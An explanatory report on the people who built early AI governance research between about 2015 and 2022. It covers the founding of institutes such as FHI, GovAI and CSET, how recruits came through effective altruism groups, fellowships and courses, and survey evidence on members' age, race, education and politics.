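# Who founded AI governance research: the demographic and ideological homogeneity of the early community

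## What was the early AI governance community, and what is it criticised for?

AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It ranges from data protection law to arms control. One strand deals with advanced AI, meaning systems powerful enough to transform economies, shift the balance of power between states or escape human control. The early AI governance community was the researchers, staff and fellows who developed this strand between about 2015 and 2022 at a handful of institutes, most of them in Oxford, Cambridge, Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area. Critics say its members were too similar: young, mostly male, trained in philosophy and economics, and recruited from a single social movement, effective altruism.

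Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their donations and often their careers. It came together in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes one of Ord's papers as a key early text. The paper showed that health programmes for poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a careless donor can easily lose 99% of the good a gift might have done. Members soon compared whole fields of work in the same way. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, explain that members rank a problem by its scale, how far extra effort could solve it, and how little attention it already gets.

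Two further ideas led much of the movement to shift its focus from malaria nets to AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Together, these ideas change how causes rank, because future people could vastly outnumber those alive today. If a trillion people could still be born, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth a million lives in expectation, which few health programmes can match.

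The calculation holds only if future people count about as much as present ones and someone can tell which actions change such tiny probabilities. Not every effective altruist was convinced. One donor whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed, who still gave mostly to malaria and deworming charities, compared these expected values to "magic numbers". A graduate student in computer science had at first doubted the arguments about AI because of what he knew about machine learning, but thinking about population ethics changed his mind.

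AI safety, the work of preventing severe harm from AI systems, is mostly technical. AI governance developed alongside it at Oxford. Sandberg says this was because researchers there came to think that a technical solution might not be enough, since getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was a separate set of problems.

### The institutions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Early on, it had three salaried researchers besides the director and spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject from about 2011, and funding rose substantially after Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Sandberg, who worked there and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, says the institute peaked at around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. The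 Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring in 2020, and FHI closed in April 2024.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) came out of FHI, but its founding date depends on whether one counts an earlier research group at Yale. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, joined FHI in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program, and GovAI says he founded the centre itself in 2018. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director, Ben Garfinkel, dates the founding to ten years earlier, which would fit the Yale group. Garfinkel was a founding member of that group, and when GovAI relaunched in 2021 after leaving Oxford, he had worked with the centre and its predecessors for about five years.

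Insiders differ on why GovAI left Oxford. Sandberg blames the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI told the effective altruism community at the time that it left because Dafoe had an opportunity at DeepMind, the AI company, and Oxford would not let him hold both posts. Both accounts may well be true. Dafoe became DeepMind's Head of Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance while chairing GovAI's board of advisers, a double role that GovAI itself said needed careful attention.

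Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) dates from 2012. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at FHI, and Sandberg calls CSER and FHI "sibling institutes". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, followed in 2016.

AI governance research came to Washington later and on a larger scale. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The grant created the largest American centre for AI policy, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence community, so he fits poorly with the picture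 of a field of young philosophers. CSET's funding was less distinctive, because Open Philanthropy had by then also become FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the companies building the technology, had their own governance and policy staff. The start dates of those teams are less clear than those of the institutes.

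### How many people there were

Nobody seems to have taken a census of this community. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a September 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest. It used staff pages, publication lists, LinkedIn and answers from employees to count researchers at each organisation, with two half-time researchers counted as one full-time. It estimated that 277 people worked in technical AI safety and 86 (range 41 to 203) in non-technical AI safety. The non-technical category covers governance and policy, plus some work on the AI safety field itself, so it is close to AI governance but not identical.

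| Institution | Started | Non-technical researchers, September 2022 (range) |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | None listed; 10 technical researchers |
| CSER, Cambridge | 2012 | 3 (2–7) |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | 4 (3–10) |
| GovAI, Oxford | 2018, after groups at Yale and Oxford | 10 (5–15) |
| CSET, Washington | 2019 | 10 (5–40) |
| OpenAI | Unclear for the policy team | 10 (1–20) |
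| DeepMind | Unclear for the policy team | 10 (1–20) |

The author had low confidence in the figures for the two companies. Of the 86 people, 47 worked at the institutions in the table, and the rest worked at smaller organisations, at Open Philanthropy itself, or alone.

Some readers thought the estimate was too high. One said it should be about 55, arguing that few people at CSET or the Cambridge centres focused on safety, and the author cut several entries in reply. There is also a case for raising it. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff by May 2022, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, an entry in an effective altruism wiki, and the count includes ten of them. Counting all of CSET's staff as part of the early community would add some 40 people and much more national security experience. Estimates of the number of AI safety researchers depend just as much on definitions.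 The post cites about 450 highly engaged effective altruists working on AI safety in 2021, which is more than its own total of 363 researchers for the whole field a year later.

I would not lean on any single number.

The evidence supports an estimate of roughly 50 to 200 full-time AI governance researchers in 2022, and there were surely fewer before that. Sandberg's photograph of the 2017 launch of the Governance of AI Program shows nine people. In a team of ten, one appointment can change a percentage by ten points. Most statistics therefore come from larger populations, such as effective altruists or AI safety researchers, and apply only partly to AI governance.

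### The other community: AI ethics

While these institutes grew, a largely separate group of researchers in AI ethics studied harm that AI was already doing, such as discrimination and surveillance. Timnit Gebru, one of the field's best-known figures, co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google says she resigned. She went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute, which TIME describes as a home for interdisciplinary work rarely found at large technology companies.

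The two communities disagree about what "safe" means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a Californian bill aimed at mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A hiring algorithm that marks down women's applications could be unsafe by the Blueprint's standard but fall well outside the bill's. This disagreement stems from another about whose safety is at stake. That question can look irrelevant to someone worried about extinction, which would kill everyone. Researchers who study automated welfare or hiring put it first, because the damage falls on particular groups while the system works as intended.

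The two are less clearly divided by where they published. GovAI posted its news on the Effective Altruism Forum, but in an early description of itself it noted that its researchers also spoke at NIPS, the machine learning conference, and at conferences of the computing societies AAAI and ACM. Its proposal for a "windfall clause", meant to spread the gains from advanced AI widely, appeared in 2020 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.

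### Four claims

Gebru took the dispute to a general readership in 2022 with a WIRED essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. She argued that effective altruism's influence on the AI research agenda was feeding a race to build harmful systems. She criticised the movement's hold over AI research in general, so her argument applies to the governance institutes only to the extent that they belonged to that movement.

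The wider criticism bundles together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Members of the early community were alike in age, sex, race and level of education.
2. Their academic training was narrow, with a lot of philosophy and economics and little law or political science.
3. They shared a worldview, in which the long-run future matters enormously and AI threatens it.
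4. They came into the field through one network, that of effective altruism.

In 2025, Taillandier and colleagues described effective altruists as typically young, male, white and highly educated, citing a 2019 survey of the movement. Their description covers the whole movement, including donors and students who never worked on AI.

Some of the criticism about training comes from inside the movement. An effective altruist told Taillandier and colleagues that hedge fund people had started one of the movement's charity evaluators and philosophers another of its organisations, and that "everybody is self-taught". This person thought outsiders were right to object, but that members had largely made up for their lack of training. Strictly, the complaint is about missing professional experience, which a group of new law graduates would also lack.

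More authors have made the claim about worldview than any other. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made it in 2021, a year before Gebru's essay, in a paper on the study of existential risk. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later grouped effective altruism and longtermism with several older ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a Truthdig discussion of their paper, Torres explained that Bostrom alone had ties to so many of these ideologies that listing them each time became unmanageable.

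Torres also correctly noted there that FHI had long shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is relevant to the claim about a single network. GovAI placed itself in the same building as both organisations when it relaunched, and in *Support work to ensure that artificial intelligence is used safely*, Effective Altruism New Zealand invites the movement's donors to fund GovAI. Still, a shared building and shared donors are weak evidence about hiring. Testing the claim requires knowing how people first heard of the field, who advised them and who recommended them for jobs.

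### Members, beliefs and omissions

Critics often move from who was in the field to what its members believed, and from there to what their work left out. Each claim needs its own evidence. Staff lists and CVs can show who was in the field, and surveys and writings can show what they believed, but only reading the research can show what it left out.

Similar backgrounds do not guarantee similar views or a narrow research agenda. Effective altruists were demographically similar but still argued about AI. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues that the leadership's turn towards existential risk had left it somewhat out of touch with other members. GovAI's early description of its work lists law, public opinion, international security and China's AI strategy, and Jeffrey Ding published a long report on China's AI capabilities there in 2018. It is therefore wrong to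 say that the field ignored law or China altogether, but harder to say whether it gave them enough attention, and from people who knew them well.

Sandberg reports that Oxford's rules made it nearly impossible for FHI to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, and that the university's insistence on conventional academic credentials at times practically blocked the institute from hiring members of under-represented groups. He has an interest in blaming the university, but if he is right, part of the homogeneity at FHI, and at GovAI before 2021, came from the employer's rules and is little evidence of what the researchers believed or whom they preferred to hire. Oxford's rules can't explain homogeneity at CSET or the companies, where they never applied.

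## How did people get into the field before 2022?

Oxford's rules limited whom FHI could appoint, but earlier steps had already shaped which junior candidates applied. A typical recruit had joined a student group or a web forum, taken career advice, gone to a conference, perhaps finished a reading course, and only then applied for a fellowship and a first job. People in the field call this sequence a recruitment pipeline. Nobody seems to have followed a cohort through all of it, so this recruit is a composite, and the figures for each step describe different people.

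### Student groups, career advice and conferences

People often encountered effective altruism first, through a university group. Leading such a group could become a career, as it did for two of the fellows in Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort*. Julia Karbing ran Effective Altruism Oxford for a year after a degree in philosophy, politics and economics, then used her fellowship to start a team that brings people into AI safety. Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran Stanford's group, co-founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and then worked on university programmes on the same subjects at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both had become recruiters, though more for AI safety than for governance.

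The effective altruism movement regularly surveys its members. In 2024, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of it from someone they knew, 15.8% from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. Local and university groups accounted for about 8%. The respondents were effective altruists of every kind, including some who joined after 2022, and there is no separate figure for those who work on AI governance.

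The change over time is more useful here than the levels. In 2014, 39.1% of respondents had come through LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, but by 2024 the share was below 10%. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, had introduced only 3–5% of respondents in 2014 and 2015. AI governance researchers who started in 2015 were therefore more likely than those who started in 2021 to have come from LessWrong, where members already argued about superintelligence, and less likely to have come through career advice.

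80,000 Hours advises people on how to do the most good with their careers, through articles, a podcast, a job board and individual advice. Several GovAI researchers appeared on the podcast, including Allan Dafoe in 2018 and Jeffrey Ding and Ben Garfinkel in 2020. When the charity surveyed its users in 2022, 61% had already known about effective altruism before they came across 80,000 Hours, so it was mostly steering people who were already interested. In the same survey, 59% counted AI safety and AI policy among the world's most pressing problems, so many had been steered towards AI or at least agreed that it was important.

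In the same survey, 61% named 80,000 Hours as the biggest influence on their careers. That figure is surely too high for the movement as a whole, because the charity recruited respondents through its own newsletter and podcast and sent targeted emails to people it had advised or recorded as successes. The movement's survey has a milder version of the same problem. In it, 59.2% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, or 53.2% if respondents referred by the charity are excluded. Both figures are higher than those for any other factor, including personal contact at 45%.

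After getting this advice, a student could go to EA Global, a conference series run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and meet the researchers who might later read their application. GovAI had five full-time researchers in 2018, and its team gave six talks at EA Global that year. In 2019 GovAI listed four more talks, including one at a regional conference in the Nordic countries. Their subjects included coordination with China and sharing the benefits of advanced AI.

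It is hard to say how much the conferences mattered. In the movement's 2024 survey, 24.9% of highly engaged members said EA Global had been important to their involvement, compared with 3.3% of less engaged members. But the comparison is partly circular, because attending these conferences helps a person count as engaged.

### The reading course

AGI Safety Fundamentals was an online course on the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. For the January to March 2022 round, the organisers offered a technical track for people from mathematics and computer science, and a governance track for people considering a career in policy. Most of the early community already had jobs by then, so the governance track could have influenced only the last people to enter the field in this period.

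The technical course for early 2023 gives a fair idea of the format. According to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, participants read and discussed set texts in small online groups for eight weeks, then spent four weeks on their own project. The course took about four hours a week, or nearly 50 hours in total, so people could fit it around a job or a degree.

The best-known figure on where participants went next is also for the technical track. *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), written by one of the organisers, reports that the share working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. The course can't be credited with the whole increase, because people who sign up are often already trying to move into the field, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many would have got there anyway.

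By the end of 2022 the same team had become BlueDot Impact. Graduates of its current governance course, *Frontier AI Governance*, still hear about jobs and fellowships through an alumni community.

### The Research Scholars Programme

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) took its first nine research scholars in October 2018. *Research Scholars Programme*, FHI's page for applicants, describes a salaried two-year contract, with help with visas, for early-career people who wanted time to work out which actions would matter most for the long-term future, a question FHI called macrostrategy. Scholars could work on AI governance, but also on biosecurity, technical AI safety, forecasting or setting up a new organisation. Open Philanthropy paid for at least part of the programme. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* lists the grant under building capacity to deal with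 global catastrophic risks, separately from its AI grants.

Scholars met a personal adviser every two weeks, could take on four six-week supervised projects a year, and spent three to six months of the second year on a larger project. Otherwise they decided for themselves what to do.

Applicants sent FHI a CV, a covering letter, the names of two referees and a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words. In the statement they listed questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable for the world, then described two of the projects in more detail, including their biggest concerns about each. FHI gave the longlisted candidates a trial task and interviewed the best of them.

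FHI looked for curious, proactive people who paid attention to "scope and long-term impact". Research experience was optional. For the junior post, it wanted a degree in a relevant technical subject, such as mathematics, statistics, computer science, physics, chemistry, biology, economics or analytic philosophy. It called this a soft requirement and added that social scientists and historians might also do well, but neither list included law.

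FHI's intake of scholars was fairly open for a programme that shared its office and daily lunches with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What percentage of people would you estimate were chosen from cold applications?*, a member of the selection committee estimated from memory that nearly half of the successful applicants were strangers to everyone on the committee, and that about half of the others had had a single conversation with this member. The committee therefore knew roughly a quarter better than that, or about five of the 19 scholars in the first two cohorts. One of the first nine scholars, who tended to think effective altruism too insular, was pleasantly surprised by how the cohort had turned out. However, applicants the committee didn't know could still have spent years in an effective altruism student group elsewhere, and there are no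 figures on how many had.

The same discussion covered avoidable mistakes that led to otherwise good applications being rejected. Some applicants sounded too confident about their ideas, and some described the value of their research "too narrowly instead of discussing long-term value". Marking down the second mistake was fair for a programme about the long-term future, but it also favoured applicants who had already learned to describe their work in those terms.

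The programme's manager collected comments from about 11 of its 19 scholars for *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like*, and warned that the comments were probably not representative. Several scholars loved the freedom, while others missed having senior people around who knew their subject. One wrote that it took some getting used to the "extremely consequentialist flavour" of the place, meaning its habit of judging everything by results. Another felt academically isolated as one of only a few philosophers, which doesn't fit the usual picture of FHI.

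Ten scholars left the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) research scholars programme in the autumn of 2020, and *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of the eight who agreed to publication. Only two of the eight went straight to jobs in AI policy or AI ethics: Ashwin Acharya became a research analyst at CSET, and Carina Prunkl took a fellowship at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Three stayed at FHI, one of them to manage the programme. Of the other three, one began a doctorate, one began a master's degree in economics, and one took up a $200,000 grant to start a research institute. The programme supplied few AI governance researchers, but its scholars had more influence on who entered the field next, because they helped to run the summer fellowships of 2019 and 2020 and mentored junior researchers.

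Nor did the programme keep out dissenters. Carla Zoe Cremer, co-author of the 2021 critique of existential risk studies, had been a research scholar.

### Summer fellowships and the first job

The Centre for Effective Altruism ran a summer research fellowship until 2019, when it had eleven fellows. FHI took it over in 2020 and held it online because of the pandemic. The organisers, Rose Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, described it frankly in *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*. They chose 27 fellows, from undergraduates to postdocs, based on a CV, a research proposal and an interview, and paid them stipends for six weeks. Thirteen of the fellows worked on AI governance, more than the nine core researchers at GovAI, the best-known institute in the field, that year.

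GovAI launched its own fellowship in 2019. More than 250 people applied and five got in. GovAI planned spring and summer cohorts for 2020, and late that year it expected to reopen applications in spring 2021. By 2022 it had summer and winter rounds. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes a three-month fellowship for early-career people from "a variety of disciplines", but gives no breakdown of those disciplines. For summer 2023, GovAI encouraged applications from anyone who was interested in its work and considering a career on the long-term implications of advanced AI. Fellows worked in Oxford on their own project with a mentor, and the stipend covered travel, accommodation and living costs.

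| Programme and intake | Applications | Entrants | Entrants per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scholars Programme, first cohort | about 150 | 9 | 6 |
| Research Scholars Programme, second cohort | about 250 | 10 | 4 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism summer fellowship, 2019 | about 90 | 11 | 12 |
| GovAI Fellowship, summer 2019 | over 250 | 5 | under 2 |
| FHI summer fellowship, 2020 | about 300 | 27 | 9 |

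That makes more than 1,000 applications for 62 places, though some people no doubt applied several times. A few applicants to the Research Scholars Programme turned down an offer, so its acceptance rate was slightly higher than the table shows.

There is less evidence on first jobs. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* reports that past fellows went to work in government, at GovAI itself, at OpenAI, at the think tank RAND and at the AI Now Institute, which belongs to the AI ethics side of the field. Others went to universities such as MIT and Stanford. GovAI named the employers but didn't publish how many fellows went to each. By the end of 2020 it also had affiliates at OpenAI, DeepMind, CSET and GitHub, so a student who met one GovAI researcher could get introductions to several other employers.

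### How the pipeline favoured people who were alike

Small advantages compound over the steps into a field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups are equal in size and ability but only one has ties to effective altruism. If 60% of the people with ties get through each of five steps, against 50% of those without, people with ties end up outnumbering the others by about two and a half to one (1.2 to the fifth power is 2.49) and fill 71% of the places. This can happen without anyone intending it, and with only nine places to fill, or five, nobody at any one step could see it happening.

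In December 2018 Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of operations, used the *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report* to point readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to the centre's job openings and offer to answer their questions. GovAI later advertised its fellowship on the Forum, as did CERI, a Cambridge initiative on existential risk, for a paid ten-week fellowship in 2022 that was open to undergraduates. Posting there is free and reaches people who already care about the subject, but a competition lawyer or a civil servant would have had little reason to be reading it. GovAI also had its own website and sought out Oxford doctoral students. It never published where its 250 applicants had heard of the fellowship, so the effect of the Forum is a guess.

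Personal ties mattered after selection as much as before it. Hadshar and Lorch found 18 mentors by writing to people in their own network, at FHI, Cambridge, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and two other institutes. They also arranged about 80 introductions, mostly to FHI researchers. The median fellow began the summer knowing five people they could ask for advice about the long-term future, and ended it knowing eleven. Two fellows went on to paid work with their mentors, and in both cases the organisers had matched the pair partly because they expected them to get on. The organisers said they didn't know how much this personal fit had mattered. Matching people this way is sensible mentoring, but people often get on because they are similar, so it may also have helped fellows who resembled their mentors get paid work.

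Personal contact does not always bring in more of the same people. In effective altruism's 2024 survey, 25.5% of women had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, compared with 15.2% of men. Non-white respondents more often came through 80,000 Hours (22.4%, compared with 13.4% of white respondents). If the movement had relied only on its blogs and forums, it might well have ended up with even fewer women, since men were about twice as likely as women to have come from LessWrong. Personal contact does seem to sort people by commitment. Among highly engaged members, 60.9% called it important to their involvement, compared with 26.5% of less engaged members.

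Some employers also screened for what the movement calls value alignment, meaning that a candidate shares the organisation's goals. The Global Priorities Institute, which shared FHI's office and studies how to do the most good, did so openly. It asked applicants to its 2022 programmes for a statement on their interest in and experience of "global priorities research and/or effective altruism". FHI screened less directly, through the research statement. People who got in could still feel the lack of a shared background. In feedback from the 2020 summer fellows, one complaint was of too much of an "in" culture around effective altruism and rationality, and another was of feeling unwelcome in conversations where everyone else knew more about the movement. Both complaints may have come from the same person, and most of the 27 fellows enjoyed the summer. But the feedback doesn't include anyone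 who was put off applying by the same culture.

There is a decent argument for this kind of screening. FHI gave its scholars two years of salary and almost complete freedom, with little oversight. An employer who won't tell people what to work on has good reason to check what they are likely to choose. Selection also took a lot of staff time for such small institutes. Filling the 2020 summer fellowship took about three weeks of the organisers' time, plus 40 to 60 hours from some 20 colleagues who read applications, whereas checking for a shared goal is quick. The argument is strongest for a programme like FHI's, which existed to serve that goal. It is weaker for a post in, say, export controls, where a manager can set the questions and the person mainly needs to know how export licences work.

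Money was less of a barrier than critics sometimes suppose. The reading and the student groups were unpaid, but all the fellowships described here paid a salary or a stipend. Location was probably a bigger obstacle. Research scholars had to live in the UK and come to the Oxford office about three days a week. GovAI's fellows moved to Oxford for three months, and CERI's to Cambridge for ten weeks. Moving is much easier for a 23-year-old than for a mid-career regulator with a family, who would be giving up a permanent job for a short placement with no promise of further work. When FHI ran its summer programme online, applications more than tripled compared with the previous year, and the organisers thought the number of strong candidates had grown in proportion. The online format doesn't explain all of that increase, because the pandemic had also cancelled many people's other plans.

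In 2015, the institutes may have been unable to recruit more widely because hardly anyone else wanted to do this work. That explanation doesn't fit the figures for 2019, when GovAI had 50 applicants for every fellowship place and its core team grew from five to seven. Hadshar and Lorch also found more promising applicants than they had expected. By then the shortage was of places and of senior people to supervise. The application figures are all for junior programmes, however, so they don't rule out a lack of interest among experienced lawyers or officials. Nobody knows how many senior candidates considered the field and decided against it.

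Student groups and summer fellowships were never the only way into the field. In 2019 GovAI took on Hiski Haukkala, a Finnish professor of international relations, as a policy expert, and hosted the economist Anton Korinek and the political scientists Robert Trager, Joslyn Barnhart and Sarah Kreps. Trager and Barnhart returned in 2020 as visiting senior researchers. All of them were invited as established academics and mostly kept their posts elsewhere, so they added more to GovAI's research than to the pool of young people who would later fill its permanent jobs.

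## How young, white, highly educated and politically alike was it?

The usual evidence that the early AI governance community was young, white and left-leaning comes from the regular survey of effective altruists, which has no separate figures for AI governance. A second survey, of a smaller group closer to the field, also covers education. Only the first covers age, race and politics, so conclusions about those depend heavily on who fills it in.

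### Who answers the EA Survey

Researchers at Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in effective altruism, analyse the EA Survey, which has run every year or two since 2014. Its respondents are self-selected. Whetstone and Hurford thank 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the blogger Scott Alexander, among others, for sharing the survey in *EA Survey 2018 Series*. In 2020, 23% of respondents came to the survey through 80,000 Hours, 20% through the Effective Altruism Forum and 15% through local groups.

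No list of effective altruists exists from which to draw a random sample. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* cites estimates ranging from about 4,700 to about 13,000 active members. It also mentions an informal poll at the Oxford offices of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and FHI, in which 39% had taken the survey. GovAI's researchers worked alongside these people, so the survey probably missed most people even that close to the field.

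Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged effective altruists are less likely to answer the EA Survey. In 2020 the least engaged respondents were also older, so the whole movement was probably somewhat older than the survey suggests. This bias matters less for AI governance. In the section of *EA Survey 2020* on causes, support for longtermist causes rose with engagement, and the survey counts a job at an effective altruist organisation as a sign of high engagement. It therefore best reached people like the researchers at FHI or GovAI. It would miss an analyst at CSET who came from the intelligence services and had never called herself an effective altruist.

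The figures for age and race are fairly stable across different groups of respondents. In Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, the median age in 2020 ranged from 26 to 31 and the white share from 76% to 88%, depending on which link respondents had followed to the survey. People who refused further contact, a rough proxy for those who never answer, were about as young and as white as the rest. The figures for politics are less certain because the 2020 survey did not include a question about it.

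### Age and race

| Year | Respondents | Median age | White | Left or centre left | Right or centre right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,607 | 28 | 83.4% | 61% | Not reported |
| 2019 | 2,513 | 28 | 80.5% | 72% | Just over 3% |
| 2020 | 2,166 | 27 | 81.5% | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2022 | 3,567 | 29 | 78.0% | 76.8% | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 2,078 | 31 | 75.0% | 70% | 4.5% |

The white shares come from the 2024 survey's recalculation of earlier years, and some differ from the figures people usually quote. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reported 76% white, but that figure leaves out anyone who ticked white along with another category. The recalculated share fell by more than six points between 2020 and 2024, while comparing the original 76% with the 75% of 2024 suggests almost no change. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* also gave a low figure, 78%, because many people skipped the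 question.

Effective altruists stood out most for their youth. Of those surveyed in 2020, 82% were 34 or younger, and the median respondent had got involved at 24. The sample had fewer people over 34 than people who weren't white. In a profession that people enter at 22 and leave at 65, with the same number joining every year, about 30% of members would be under 35. Students, who made up nearly a third of the 2020 respondents, explain only part of the gap.

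Members were young because the movement was about ten years old and did much of its recruiting at universities. Their median age rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024, and the people joining are older too.

AI governance researchers were probably older than the average respondent to the 2020 survey, because they had finished their degrees and found jobs. Only 20% of respondents who worked at effective altruist organisations had joined the movement after 2017. If the survey's age profile had held for the 86 non-technical researchers estimated in 2022, about 15 would have been 35 or over. The real number was likely higher, especially if all of CSET is counted.

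It is harder to judge whether the field was unusually white. An 80% white workforce would be unremarkable in Britain, but in the United States it would be well above the white share of the population. Other think tanks would be a fairer comparison, but few publish the data. PBS noted that most American think tanks don't have to disclose who works for them. SmartThinking's *Diversity Report 2020* (2020) urged British think tanks to collect diversity data on their staff, and cited the Brookings Institution in Washington as the model.

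PBS also described law schools and other graduate programmes as a main route into American think tanks, and cited a figure that 3% of UCLA's law students were black. So hiring more lawyers from the usual places could have left the field just as white.

### Education

In the 2019 survey of the movement, Rethink Charity found that 94% of respondents had a degree or were finishing one, with 16% at doctoral level. Those levels would be fairly normal in a research institute, so where people studied is more informative. Of the respondents who named their university, 20% had done their first degree at one of the world's top 20.

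Sleegers and Moss reported in *EA Survey 2022* that 61.3% of respondents had attended universities outside the world's top 250. Two years later, nearly 80% of respondents who named a university had attended one in the top 200. That change is too large to be plausible in two years. The 2022 figure probably counts people who named no university as having attended a low-ranked one, so it is weak evidence against the charge of elitism.

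Respondents to the 2020 survey who lived in the United States also tended to come from university-educated families. Of these respondents, 11.5% were the first generation of their family to attend university, compared with about a third of American students generally in 2011–12 and around 15% of students at Harvard.

The skew is much stronger among people closer to AI governance. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people whom it or its advisers considered especially promising for longtermist work, including AI, biosecurity and movement building. It invited 242 people, and 217 answered. Open Philanthropy reported that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were doing one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. 44% had done their first degree at one, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey.

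Some of that difference reflects how Open Philanthropy chose respondents. Its advisers could only put forward people they knew, and they were more likely to know someone at Oxford or Stanford. But the early institutes recruited from the same circles, so this survey is probably a better guide to AI governance than the larger one. In Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the effective altruism groups at four universities, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, account for 40–55% of the influence that respondents credited to such groups. Respondents had first come across the movement's ideas at an average age of 20.

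### Politics

In 2022, left-leaning respondents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 26 to one. By 2024 the ratio had fallen to about 16 to one. That year, 11.9% of respondents were in the centre and 7.3% were libertarian. The 2018 figure of 61% probably understates the share on the left, because Rethink Charity described the 2019 figure of 72% as very similar to the year before.

In 2022 the left-leaning group was split almost evenly between "left" and "centre left". By the next survey, 61 of the 228 people who had chosen "left" and whom the researchers could trace had switched to "centre left".

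Readers of the 2022 results disagreed about whether the skew meant much. One thought it was mostly an artefact, arguing that educated city professionals call themselves left to show which group they belong to, and that the movement's real outlook was a technocratic liberalism that an old-school moderate Republican could share. Another, a self-described centre-right libertarian, thought the political imbalance was at least as serious as the one between the sexes. The first view has some merit, because the survey asked respondents in some 60 countries a single left–right question, and "left" means different things in Texas and Berlin, but this doesn't explain why so few chose "right".

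Exposure doesn't explain the imbalance either. In the same discussion, a member of the survey team reported that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism. If exposure alone explained the imbalance, the movement would have had about two left-leaning members for every right-leaning one, rather than 26. Comparing American parties with an international left–right scale is crude, but a better comparison wouldn't close that gap.

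Even so, nobody can say how unusual this was for a research field. Brookings' *Inclusion and Diversity Report* (2020) lists political thought among the kinds of diversity that matter, but counts only race, ethnicity and gender. The answer would also depend on the comparison group. *What Do Think Tanks Think?*, a 2022 reprint of a journal paper, found that American think-tank employees and professors of international relations differed starkly in their support for military intervention.

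If the 2022 proportions held among the 86 non-technical researchers, only two or three of them were right of centre. The field therefore had very few people to consult on how a Republican senator's office would read a proposal for AI licensing. The estimate is again most likely to be wrong for CSET, because former national security officials may not share the politics of an effective altruist student group.

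### Countries and institutions

Studying publications avoids the problem of who answers surveys. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped these by how many references they shared, assuming that papers citing the same works discuss the same subject, and discarded groups that used the terms in another sense.

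Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom produced about 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also contributed substantially, and very few authors worked outside the rich countries of the OECD. Most respondents to the 2019 EA Survey lived in the same five countries, and a similar share, 55%, lived in the US or the UK. Many of the most prolific authors worked at FHI, Cambridge's CSER, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster. Jehn and colleagues think this concentration makes it hard for researchers elsewhere to get started.

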